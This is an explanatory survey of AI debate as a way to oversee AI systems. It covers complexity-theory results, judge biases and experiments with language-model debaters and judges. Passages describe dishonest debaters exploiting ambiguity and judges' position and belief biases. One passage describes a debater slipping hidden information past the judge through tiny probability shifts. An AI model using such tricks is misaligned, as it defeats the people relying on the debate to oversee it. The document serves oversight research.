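Three of the four assignments to the formula "a or b" satisfy it. The polynomial f(a, b) = a + b − ab equals 1 on those three and 0 on the fourth, so the sum of its four values is the number of satisfying assignments. Suppose a prover falsely claims that this number is 4.

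1. The judge asks for the sum over b alone, with a left as a variable X. The true answer is X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover needs them to add up to 4, so it answers 2X + 1.
2. The judge picks a random number, say 5, and substitutes it for a. The prover now has to defend the claim that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 11. The true sum is 6.
3. The judge asks for f(5, X). The true answer is 5 − 4X. To reach a sum of 11, the prover answers 5 + X.
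4. The judge picks another random number, say 7. The prover's answer gives 12, but the judge works out for herself that f(5, 7) = −23, and rejects the claim.

The two polynomials in step 1 agree only at X = 0, so the lie would have survived that step only if the judge had picked 0. In general, two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d numbers, so a judge who draws from a large enough range will almost always expose the lie. With 100 variables, this takes about 100 questions, the same as in the halving debate. In that debate Bob had to know which half contained the error, but here the judge only has to choose numbers at random, because an error anywhere in the count changes the whole polynomial.

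This method needs a formula. The judge could compute f(5, 7) even though 5 and 7 are not truth values, but she can't ask a lawyer for an opinion on a contract whose third clause has the value 5. So IP = PSPACE can fail when a computation consults a black box, such as human judgement or a large archive, and it does fail with a random oracle. The PSPACE result for debate still holds even with a black box.

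Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no single-prover method works for every computation that uses a black box. For example, if the million hidden bits are random, a lone prover can reverse their parity by misreporting just one, and the judge would have to check most of the file to have a good chance of noticing. Two debaters would find the false bit by halving the file 20 times. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) look for computations where a single prover is enough, because they doubt that two AI systems will be equally capable and that one of them will be truthful.

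Chen, Kalai and Xi show that one prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong. Suppose a judge wants to know whether most of a million expert judgements favour a drug, and 60% do. To reverse the result, a prover would have to misreport at least 10% of the judgements. If the prover must commit to all its reports in advance, a judge who checks 100 at random has at most about a 1 in 38,000 chance of missing every false one. The number of checks needed depends on the fraction of errors the computation can tolerate, not on the number of judgements. The full protocol is more complicated because each question put to the experts may depend on earlier answers.

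They also cover black boxes that behave like low-degree polynomials, for which the judge needs only one query. Any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, but computing that polynomial at a random point generally requires reading the whole database, so someone the judge trusts would have to do that work. It is also hard to see how to extend human judgement in this way. The result for robust computations therefore seems more useful for AI oversight.

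### One private question to each debater

The judge can also ask each of two competing debaters one private question. If each answers without seeing the other's question or answer, the format decides exactly the problems in PSPACE, as Feige and Kilian proved in 1997. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010) notes that a single prover who answers only one question can't do as well unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

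The literature uses the name RG(1) for two different formats. Feige and Kilian counted a question and its answer as one round, so they used RG(1) for the format with one private question. Later authors count turns, meaning messages between the judge and each debater, so they call that format RG(2) and use RG(1) for a blind exchange without questions. "One-round refereed games decide PSPACE" and "one-turn refereed games decide S2P" are therefore both true.

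Exact counting shows how one question can help. Suppose the debaters disagree about how many assignments satisfy a formula with m variables. Questioning a single prover would take m rounds, but the judge can do the following instead:

1. She secretly draws m random numbers and a random position i between 1 and m.
2. She chooses one debater by coin flip, sends that debater the first i − 1 numbers, and asks for the polynomial that an honest prover would give at that point. If i = 1, the debater must also state the total count, and loses if the polynomial doesn't add up to it.
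3. She sends the other debater the first i numbers and asks for the polynomial that comes next.
4. She substitutes the i-th number into the first polynomial and compares the result with the sum of the second polynomial's values at 0 and 1. If i = m, there is no next polynomial, so she compares the result with the formula's value, which she computes herself.
5. If the two figures agree, she flips a coin to pick the winner. If they differ, the debater who received fewer numbers loses.

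The last rule can blame a debater for a mismatch the other one caused. But a liar who receives, say, seven numbers can't tell whether the honest debater received six or eight. If the liar answers with a polynomial that adds up to the wrong sum, the honest debater takes the blame if it received six, but the liar almost always takes the blame if the honest debater received eight. These cases are equally likely, so the liar's gains and losses nearly cancel out. The exception is the liar's first polynomial, which has to match its false total. The honest debater never takes the blame for that one, so it wins with probability at least about 1/2 + 1/(4m).

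With 100 variables, that is 50.25%. This advantage is very small, but it shrinks only polynomially as the formula grows, which is enough to meet the definition of a refereed game. A blind exchange can't settle exact counts at all unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The judge can't fix this by flipping coins after she reads the blind arguments, because the debaters would have had to write down a polynomial for every number she might draw. She also can't announce all the numbers to both debaters first, because a liar could then choose a false polynomial that is right at the number she drew.

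If the judge can question both debaters privately over polynomially many rounds, the format decides exactly EXP. The EXP upper bound also covers debates with many simultaneous rounds in which the correct side wins only with high probability, because the judge can pass each debater's messages to the other. Gutoski and Wu (2012) showed in *Parallel approximation of min-max problems* that the format decides only PSPACE if the judge finishes questioning the yes-side before she starts on the no-side, or if her questions are random numbers. To get beyond PSPACE, she has to go back and forth between the debaters, using one's private answers to decide what to ask the other.

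When the number of turns is fixed at three or more, the class lies somewhere between PSPACE and EXP. Gutoski and Wu did not know exactly where, and Gutoski still listed the question as open in a 2013 revision.

Debaters can also ask the questions. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often exploited ambiguous words. In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, a debater used "the iceberg" to mean sometimes the ice and the air together and sometimes the ice alone, depending on which part of the argument was under attack. Their remedy, cross-examination, lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has been said since, so it can't adjust its answer accordingly. In theory, cross-examination expands the problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have exponentially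 long proofs that a computer can check in exponential time.

### Debaters with limited computing power

All these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the halving debate, Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong, and for very large ranges perhaps no real system could work that out.

Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem in a physics debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. Barnes, who was playing both sides, was confident the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle to argue that they would differ. Barnes was sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Researchers now call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

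*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives a cleaner example. Alice claims that a large number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor. A fast test shows both debaters that the number is composite, so they know that Alice is lying about some interval. But nobody knows how to find a factor in a reasonable time. If Bob picks intervals at random, he is about as likely to succeed as if he had tried to guess a factor.

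Counting has the same weakness. If a debater's total is too high by 1,000, she can spread the error evenly over both halves each time the count is split. An opponent who can only estimate the counts has to guess which half to challenge, and each guess cuts the error still in dispute by about half. After about ten guesses, the part in dispute may contain no error.

One solution is to have one debater write out every step of its argument. The other debater points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2023 that an honest debater can then always win using a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This requires that a person can check any single step, that the whole argument is only polynomially long, and that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately.

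Human judgements vary from person to person, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. If a debater says that 75% of reviewers would find a flaw in a certain study, its opponent can challenge the figure, and the judge then polls reviewers. The number of reviewers she needs grows with the square of K, which measures how much small changes in these probabilities can alter the final answer. In the worst case, K is as large as the number of steps, and the debate doesn't reduce the judge's work. One example is the parity of a million judgements, which depends equally on every one of them.

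Prover-estimator debate works without the full argument. Alice breaks her claim into a few subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true instead of finding the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the subclaim she picked until they reach one small enough for the judge to check. Alice gets a larger reward the further off Bob's estimates are, provided she named the direction correctly.

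In the factoring example, Alice might divide the possible factors into ten intervals, and Bob gives each a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she'll probably pick an interval without one, and Bob's estimate will be off by only 0.1. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error will be only 0.01, so Alice earns almost nothing from an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

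Bob can also express doubt about many true subclaims at once, so an honest Alice can only be sure of winning if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if giving every subclaim a probability ε of being wrong changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug support it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to change the majority, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 100 essential steps, ρ is 100. If exactly one step is wrong and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the proof always fails.

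An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this. If no stable argument exists, the protocol may reject a true claim, but an honest Bob can still defeat false ones on average. His computation grows by a factor of about 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

A useful training signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates, where d is the number of rounds. For the parity of a million bits, each halving has a ρ of 2, and 20 halvings would take about a million debates, so the judge could read the whole file instead. The protocol saves work only when much of the evidence is redundant, and in that case a single prover is enough in the work of Chen, Kalai and Xi.

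Neither protocol reaches PSPACE with limited debaters. Both cover problems in which some polynomially long argument would convince a person who checked all of it. Such problems already lie inside S2P, since the side with the argument can submit it and the judge can read it. These protocols save the judge time. The theorems showing that debate can decide more problems than a single exchange still assume debaters who can find any flaw.

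Extra rounds also give a debater more chances to influence the judge without affecting the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can reveal information about an unrelated question by shifting each of its probability estimates too slightly for its opponent to challenge successfully. The amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if the judge reaches the right answer.

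## Whether real judges can make the comparison

The class S2P describes what a single simultaneous exchange can decide before an ideal judge. The theory assumes that she:

- applies a rule designed for the question;
- reads both arguments in full;
- makes few enough mistakes to leave a clear gap between true and false questions;
- ignores length, style and order unless the rule tells her otherwise.

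An algorithm can be designed to meet these conditions, but people and language models often don't meet them. A blind exchange also gives human and model judges less help than a sequential one, because nobody else reads both arguments.

### A rule for each question

S2P allows a different judge for each problem, and the judges in the examples so far used rules that had little in common. One compared satisfying assignments, and another looked for the first disagreement between two transcripts. If a judge uses the wrong rule, the correct side may have no irrefutable argument.

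Suppose the question is whether the largest group of mutual friends has exactly 300 people, and the true number is 290. The yes-side can't name a group of 300, and the no-side can't name a group of 301. The no-side should win, because the rule requires the yes-side to produce a group of 300. But a judge who only asks which side argued better sees two failed attempts. If the yes-side lists 300 people who nearly all know one another, she may find that more convincing than anything the no-side submits.

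Irving and colleagues suggest telling human judges that the winner is "the agent who said the most useful true thing". A judge given only this instruction has to work out for herself which side has the burden of proof.

They also warn that people may find it unintuitive that a debater should win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. In competitive debating, a team loses points for every argument it leaves unanswered. If Bob makes one moving point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one. The rule for comparing two transcripts is just as strict, because the judge has to decide the whole case on the first line where the transcripts differ, however good the rest of the losing one looks.

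### Nobody else has read both arguments

In a sequential exchange, the last speaker has read everything, so along with his reply he can write out the judge's entire calculation, line by line, ending in a verdict for his side. If the verdict is wrong, at least one line must be wrong, so she only has to check that each line follows from the earlier ones. She can give different lines to different people to check.

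In a blind exchange, neither side can write out this whole calculation, because it depends on both arguments, but each can prepare the part that concerns its own. If the question is which delivery route is cheapest, each side can add up the cost of its own route, and the judge only has to check the sums and compare the totals.

Preparation helps much less when the judge has to combine the two arguments in many ways. In Russell and Sundaram's method for removing coin flips, the yes-side might submit 100 strings and the no-side 10,000, and the judge may have to test every combination, a million in all. Each test uses one string from each side, so debaters who can't see each other's arguments can't write out any of the tests for her, though a last speaker could write out all of them. A different rule might sometimes make the comparison easier, but the judge would still have to make it without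 help.

Letting a debater respond to the calculation reduces the judge's work further. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Alice writes out the judge's calculation after the original debate, and Bob points to a step he considers wrong. The judge checks only that step. If the calculation is a circuit of a million logic gates, the judge reads 23 bits, with 20 identifying the gate Bob chose and three giving Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs.

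The paper defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input or the transcript, to decide it correctly when the honest side plays well. The measure does not include how much the debaters write. The paper's main theorem is that the problems with a debate query complexity of O(log n), where n is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE, except that the judge also gets a fixed set of notes of polynomial length for each input length. So if a long debate can decide a problem, it can do so with a judge who reads very little.

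A judge in a blind exchange can sometimes read just as little, as with the hidden table of a million cells. But to find the parity of a million-bit file, she had to read 1,000 bits of the file and enough of the two lists to find a block where they differed. Neither debater could point to that block in advance.

A small final check can also help a judge who doesn't understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. The debate narrows to whether the free functor is unique. Both debaters accept that this functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. A judge who has never heard of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. In a blind exchange, she would have to find this step in the proof herself.

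The method in *Debate is efficient with your time* requires debaters to write down how the judge reaches a verdict, which nobody can do for a human judge. The paper leaves open what happens when the judge is a large language model or some other opaque system. Debaters could in principle write out every multiplication inside an AI judge, but a person who checked one multiplication would learn only that the arithmetic was right, not whether the AI had judged the arguments well.

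### Independent errors and shared biases

Suppose each judge picks the right side 60% of the time. If the judges err independently, a majority vote of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 98% of the time. But if all the judges are wrong about the same 40 questions in every 100, a majority vote is right only 60% of the time, however many judges vote.

In the second case, the win table contains wrong verdicts, so a judge's bias can make an argument for the wrong side irrefutable. Debaters trained to win will look for such arguments, so they matter even if they would rarely come up when debaters chose what to say at random.

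Irving and colleagues worry particularly about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They suggest remedies including majority votes, giving more weight to better judges, and training people to judge. A majority vote helps only if most of the judges don't hold the mistaken belief. They also suggest finding out which kinds of question people judge badly, since it may be enough to know which verdicts not to trust.

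The harm a bias does depends partly on who controls the feature that triggers it. The person running the debate controls the order of the arguments and can present them in both orders. The debaters control length and style. If the judge favours long arguments, both sides can write long ones, and the advantage may cancel out. Belief bias is harder to cancel, because only one side is defending the conclusion the judge already believes. When neither side can reply, the other side has to guess which mistaken belief its opponent is relying on, whereas in a longer debate it could find out and argue against it.

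### Position and style in AI judges

Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues expected that models trained to predict human verdicts would judge most debates. AI judges already compare answers in this way, and researchers have measured how much the order of the answers affects their verdicts.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four AI judges on 1,200 pairs each, showing every pair in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, reversing the order changed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the steadiest judge, GPT-OSS-120b, and on 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. If one summary in such a pair is better, the judge picks it in only one of the two orders, so it is right half the time when the order is random. Even if DeepSeek-V3.1 were right about all the other pairs, it would be right 73.5% of the time overall.

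AI judges' bias toward the first or second answer varies a great deal between models. Earlier studies most often found a preference for the first, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found a strong preference for the second in Claude Haiku 4.5. When shown pairs of summaries in both orders, this model chose whichever summary came second both times for 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times for only one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the numbers were 68 and 38. A vote among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 would hardly reduce its bias, since the copies would share it. Showing each pair in both orders would reveal the bias, but the judge would have no verdict on pairs where its choice depends on the order.

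Debates between strong opponents may be especially vulnerable to position bias. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, reports that this bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. Training both debaters to argue as well as possible would tend to produce arguments that look equally good to the judge.

Position bias can also make a judge's preferences circular. Suppose three answers are about equally good, and the judge always picks whichever comes second. If she sees A then B, B then C, and C then A, she will prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, so her choices can't reliably rank the answers.

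Scoring arguments against a rubric doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that AI judges favour scores at certain positions in the list of options. The order of the criteria in a prompt also changes the scores. Averaging over a few random orders reduced the resulting error for most models, but it improved agreement with human ratings mainly for models with a strong bias. Position was only one reason the models disagreed with people.

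Style is harder to randomise than order. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that AI judges favour text they wrote themselves, perhaps because they prefer text they find predictable. If the same model plays both debaters, the judge's preference for its own writing may cancel out, but a preference for predictable text might not. A false claim that sounds familiar could beat a surprising true one, and the honest debater can't make a surprising fact familiar without changing it.

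### Choosing between two answers

AI developers already rely on comparisons between two independently written texts. In preference training, a model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person or another AI picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train the model to write answers judges prefer. Neither answer responds to the other, so the judge has much the same task as in a blind exchange. The main difference is that the two answers don't have to defend opposing claims.

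*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make this kind of comparison between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher, after the discussion, was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Baig and colleagues estimated from other researchers' scores that experts would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the preferences 60% of the time.

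With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. If all 19 models had guessed at random, the best would have scored about 60% roughly a third of the time. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as its reasoning effort increased, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing. The other 18 models all scored within two standard deviations of chance.

When Fable 5 scored research proposals one at a time, its scores favoured the researchers' choice 58% of the time, almost as often as when it compared two proposals directly. In theory, seeing two answers together can help a judge a great deal. For example, she may be unable to tell that a delivery route isn't the cheapest until she sees a cheaper one. Comparison may have helped Fable 5 so little because one research proposal rarely reveals what is wrong with another.

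Reversing the order also changed the probability the models gave to a choice by up to 25 percentage points. Models with larger changes tended to score worse on the benchmark, even though Baig and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders.

The models also had trouble following the rule. The researchers' instructions, which the models also saw, were not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When both proposals came from the same question, the models' explanations suggested that this still drove 42% of their predictions. Removing the question improved their accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 of them. Giving the models examples of researchers' preferences didn't reliably help. The models' explanations often relied on crude patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

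The human figure of 77% measures agreement with other experts, because nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. It also applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because one researcher saw a clear difference. Before the discussions, researchers agreed only 53% of the time on pairs of proposals written for the same question. Afterwards, agreement across all such pairs was 49%. Researchers clearly agreed only on judgments they made with strong confidence after the discussion, at 68%.

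Analysis of the discussions suggests why experts disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A second judge can often catch mistakes like these. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. More judges would show which view was more common among researchers, but not which was right.

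The theory requires a gap on every question, and an average of 77% also doesn't show whether the judges meet that requirement. If each expert had a 77% chance of being right about each pair, independently of the others, adding voters would quickly make errors rare. If nearly all experts were right about the same 77% of pairs and wrong about the rest, voting would barely help. The benchmark doesn't distinguish these cases, and the difference would matter greatly in a debate, where a dishonest debater would try to exploit the pairs that experts get wrong.

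### Learning what the judge rewards

The theorems assume that the debaters know the judge's rule, but in practice they have to learn it from her verdicts, so her mistakes can affect how they argue later. Lechner and colleagues give a simple example in which the debaters take turns, but it works equally well for a blind exchange.

Suppose every question in a series has the same correct answer, either yes or no, but the debaters don't know which. On each question, each side has two possible arguments, which gives a win table with four cells. Three cells hold the correct verdict and one holds the wrong one. The wrong cell changes from question to question, and the debaters don't know where it is. The correct side always has an irrefutable argument, because one of its two arguments never leads to the wrong cell.

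Even if the debaters choose arguments at random, three quarters of the verdicts will be correct. If they cooperate and keep track of the verdicts, they will soon work out which answer is right. Lechner and colleagues proved that the debaters can then expect to make fewer than nine mistakes in total, however many questions they face.

Suppose that in a third of the debates, chosen at random, the judge gives the wrong verdict whatever the debaters submit. In the other two thirds, she is right three quarters of the time. Overall, she is right in 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of the debates, so the debaters can learn nothing from her verdicts. They can only guess the answer, and half their guesses will be wrong. In 3,000 debates, the judge fails this way about 1,000 times, and as a result the debaters are wrong about 1,500 times.

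This happens because the additional errors all favour the wrong answer. If the judge instead reversed her usual verdict in a random third of the debates, she would still be right in 7/12 of all the debates, or about 58%. The debaters could then learn the answer from a long enough series, even though she would have changed more verdicts than in the first case.

Lechner and colleagues also proved that the damage never grows much faster than in their harder examples. In those examples, debaters who would make d mistakes with a reliable judge make on the order of d × k mistakes when the judge gives k wrong verdicts. If the debaters cooperate and choose their strategy partly at random, they can keep the expected number of mistakes to at most 16 × d × k.

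Competing debaters can also fail to learn because of how their training rewards them. In another example, one debater chooses an answer and an opening argument, and the other replies. One opening always leads the judge to the correct verdict, while the other lets the replying debater determine the verdict. The first debater starts with a random answer and opening and keeps both until it loses. If the replying debater concedes whenever it can, a wrong answer with the second opening will keep winning. The first debater has a one in four chance of starting with that combination, and it will then give the wrong answer every time.

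A replying debater that wants to win would not normally concede. But if training only minimises its worst-case losses, the debater has no reason to prefer one reply over another, because in the worst case its opponent's argument is always irrefutable. Lechner and colleagues therefore recommend counting only losses that the debater could have avoided. In this example, the replying debater then challenges every weak opening, and the first debater makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before it finds the right answer and opening.

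### Giving the judge a smaller task

Li and colleagues describe a debate protocol that requires much less of the judge. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. The debaters have agreed in advance how the subclaims settle the original claim, for example by majority. Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument. Alice breaks that subclaim down in the same way, and after a fixed number of rounds the judge decides a single small question.

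Suppose Alice's claim is true if more than half of the published papers on a topic are correct and support it. She says that two thirds do. If her claim is false, at most half do, so she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. He picks a paper at random from the two thirds she counts in her favour, and has at least a one in four chance of picking one she misreported.

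If Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single misreported paper could reverse the majority, and Bob would have little chance of finding that paper. The protocol therefore lets him win by objecting that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

With three rounds and a one-in-four chance in each, a single debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/64. About 300 repetitions expose it with 99% probability. If each claim has 99 subclaims, the judge makes about 300 small judgments instead of nearly a million. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can use far fewer judgments on the same argument if it can only ask the judge questions and cannot examine how she reaches her answers.

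This is much easier than comparing two long arguments, but the protocol isn't a blind exchange, because Alice needs to know which subclaim Bob picked before she can break it down further. To submit everything at once, she would have to write out all the subclaims, including the nearly one million at the lowest level.

The repetitions also leave little room for random errors. Alice has to win all 300 debates, so if the judge gets 1% of small questions wrong, an honest Alice has about a 95% chance of losing at least one. Having five judges vote on each question would reduce that chance to about 0.3% if their errors were independent.

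Voting would not correct a bias that all five judges shared. Li and colleagues treat the judge's answer to each small question as correct by definition, so if the judges wrongly distrust every paper from a certain country, the protocol will reliably reach whatever conclusion follows from rejecting those papers.

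## Experiments with and without rebuttal

In theory, a debate can decide more if at least one side can reply to the other. Experiments with real judges have mostly not found this advantage. Judges who read only the opening arguments have usually been right about as often as judges who also read the replies. But most of these experiments used questions on which a reply could add little. In one of the most careful experiments, the shortened debate still let one side read the other's answer before writing its own.

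### Arguments about short stories

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested debates between people in which each side made one argument, simultaneously and without rebuttal. They hired 14 writers to read stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction, and argue for answers to multiple-choice questions about them. For each question, one argument defended the right answer and another defended a tempting wrong one. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three quotes from the story. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer.

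The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose between the two answers. Sometimes they had only the story, sometimes they also had the quotes, and sometimes they had both the quotes and the arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotes. Adding the arguments did not improve their results further.

In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments. Judges who said they had read the quotes were more accurate than those who hadn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference to accuracy. Parrish and colleagues suggest that because the arguments were independent of each other, they may have misled some judges, and that debate may need counter-arguments that point out flaws in the other side's case. They also considered the time limit artificial, although pilot tests with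 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave almost the same accuracy.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) then added counter-arguments. New writers read the existing arguments and attacked one of them, again with quotes. The judges were 16 people who had done well in a pilot, and they had five minutes for each judgment. They judged each question after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments, and could abstain if unsure. In the control condition, they saw the story and quotes but no arguments.

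| | Without arguments | With arguments |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment | 74.8% right, 17.1% wrong | 72.8% right, 20.4% wrong |
| Second judgment | 74.8% right, 17.5% wrong | 72.2% right, 20.7% wrong |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Parrish and colleagues then changed the payments so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. With arguments, the share of correct answers rose from 60.6% at the first judgment to 64.7% at the second. But it rose almost as much without arguments, from 63.3% to 66.7%, so the counter-arguments probably didn't cause the increase.

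Poor writing does not obviously explain the result, since two people graded a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments out of 10 and the average was above 7. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate may not suit reading comprehension but might still help with highly technical questions. Their judges also had little need for the debaters, because they could search the story themselves and answered about three quarters of the questions correctly without reading any arguments.

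### Judges who could not see the story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) later used questions from the same collection in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, but hid the story from the judges, who knew only what the debaters told them. The debaters were language models, and software marked each quote that appeared in the story. In each of three rounds, both sides wrote up to 150 words at the same time, after reading everything from any earlier rounds. Human judges were then right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

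Debate clearly helped these judges, but longer debates did not help them more. Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds from one to six on 400 questions, and AI judges did best after one or two. The accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, fell significantly after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed high. One round in this experiment is a single simultaneous exchange, so the blind format did as well as any longer one. Khan and colleagues still used three rounds in their main experiments, because debaters need a second round to criticise each other and a third to defend themselves.

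*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and either the same model or a weaker one judged. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues also compared simultaneous rounds with sequential ones, in which the second speaker reads the first speaker's latest argument before replying. They again found no significant difference. This comparison provides little evidence about blind arguments, because both formats allow replies over several rounds.

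Speaking order can still affect which debater wins. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) compared models by Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses. GPT-4o did much better in simultaneous debates than in sequential ones, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did better in sequential ones, although the overall ranking of models hardly changed. These ratings measure how often a model persuades the judge, so they don't show which format leads to more correct verdicts.

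### Training the debaters

Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues told existing models to debate without training them to win. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained theirs to win in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debaters, copies of the small open model Llama 3 8B, learned first from transcripts of earlier debates, then by practising against themselves and favouring whichever speeches made the judge more confident in their side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that Arnesen and colleagues had trained on human verdicts, and it could not see the story.

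In the main format Arnesen and colleagues tested, both sides wrote an opening at the same time, read the other's, and then both wrote a reply. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. They also trained separate debaters for a format with only the openings, and judges were just as accurate on those debates. So the replies did not make judges more accurate, even when the debaters had been trained to write them.

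The same experiment included a second kind of blind exchange. In consultancy, the judge hears a single adviser, who argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. Arnesen and colleagues trained advisers for this and then combined their speeches in several ways:

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser | 68% |
| Two opposing advisers in separate hearings, with the results averaged | 72% |
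| Two opposing advisers together, neither having read the other | 75% |
| A debate with replies | 77% |

The last two rows have the same number of speeches, so the extra 2 points don't come from giving the judge more speeches to read. Nearly all the difference is on hard questions. Before self-play training, Arnesen and colleagues asked their debating model which answer it would prefer to defend, and it chose the right one 66% of the time. On the questions where it chose the right answer, the judge was right 82.5% of the time after a debate and 82.2% after two blind advisers. On the harder questions, where it chose the wrong answer, the judge was right 65.7% of the time after a debate and 62.0% after two blind advisers.

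This pattern would make sense if replies mattered most when the truth was hard to find. But the advisers and debaters were also trained differently. Arnesen and colleagues think that facing an opponent during training may have discouraged the debaters from exploiting the judge's weaknesses, which could explain the gap even if replies had no effect. They conclude that either the debaters don't refute each other in a meaningful way or the judge doesn't benefit from their refutations.

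One of their transcripts suggests the debaters were at least partly responsible. The question is why a family is travelling through space. One side quotes a character who looks forward to having many babies as evidence of a mission to colonise planets. The other replies that the quote is only about the family's "reproductive strategy". Each side accuses the other of misinterpreting its quote, and a judge who can't read the story can't tell who is right.

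### A critic who reads the answer first

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied tasks in which the judge sees everything the debaters see. One model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem, and a second copy, the critic, says whether it agrees. Both then make two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Neither debater has to defend a position it doesn't believe, and both can win. The comparison format is a form of consultancy in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

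The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require the solver to work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. A solution counted as correct if it passed hidden tests or matched the exact answer. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones. When most solutions were correct, a judge that approved nearly everything would have scored well on plain accuracy.

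The table gives the gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The third column compares the full debate with the proposer's one-sided defence. The last column compares the solution plus the critic's opening with the solution alone.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from full debate | Gain from critic's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 18.5 (14.6 to 22.5) |
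| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 17.7 (7.4 to 27.9) |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 14.0 (3.6 to 24.0) |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | −1.6 (−3.9 to 0.8) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 2.3 (−1.0 to 5.7) |

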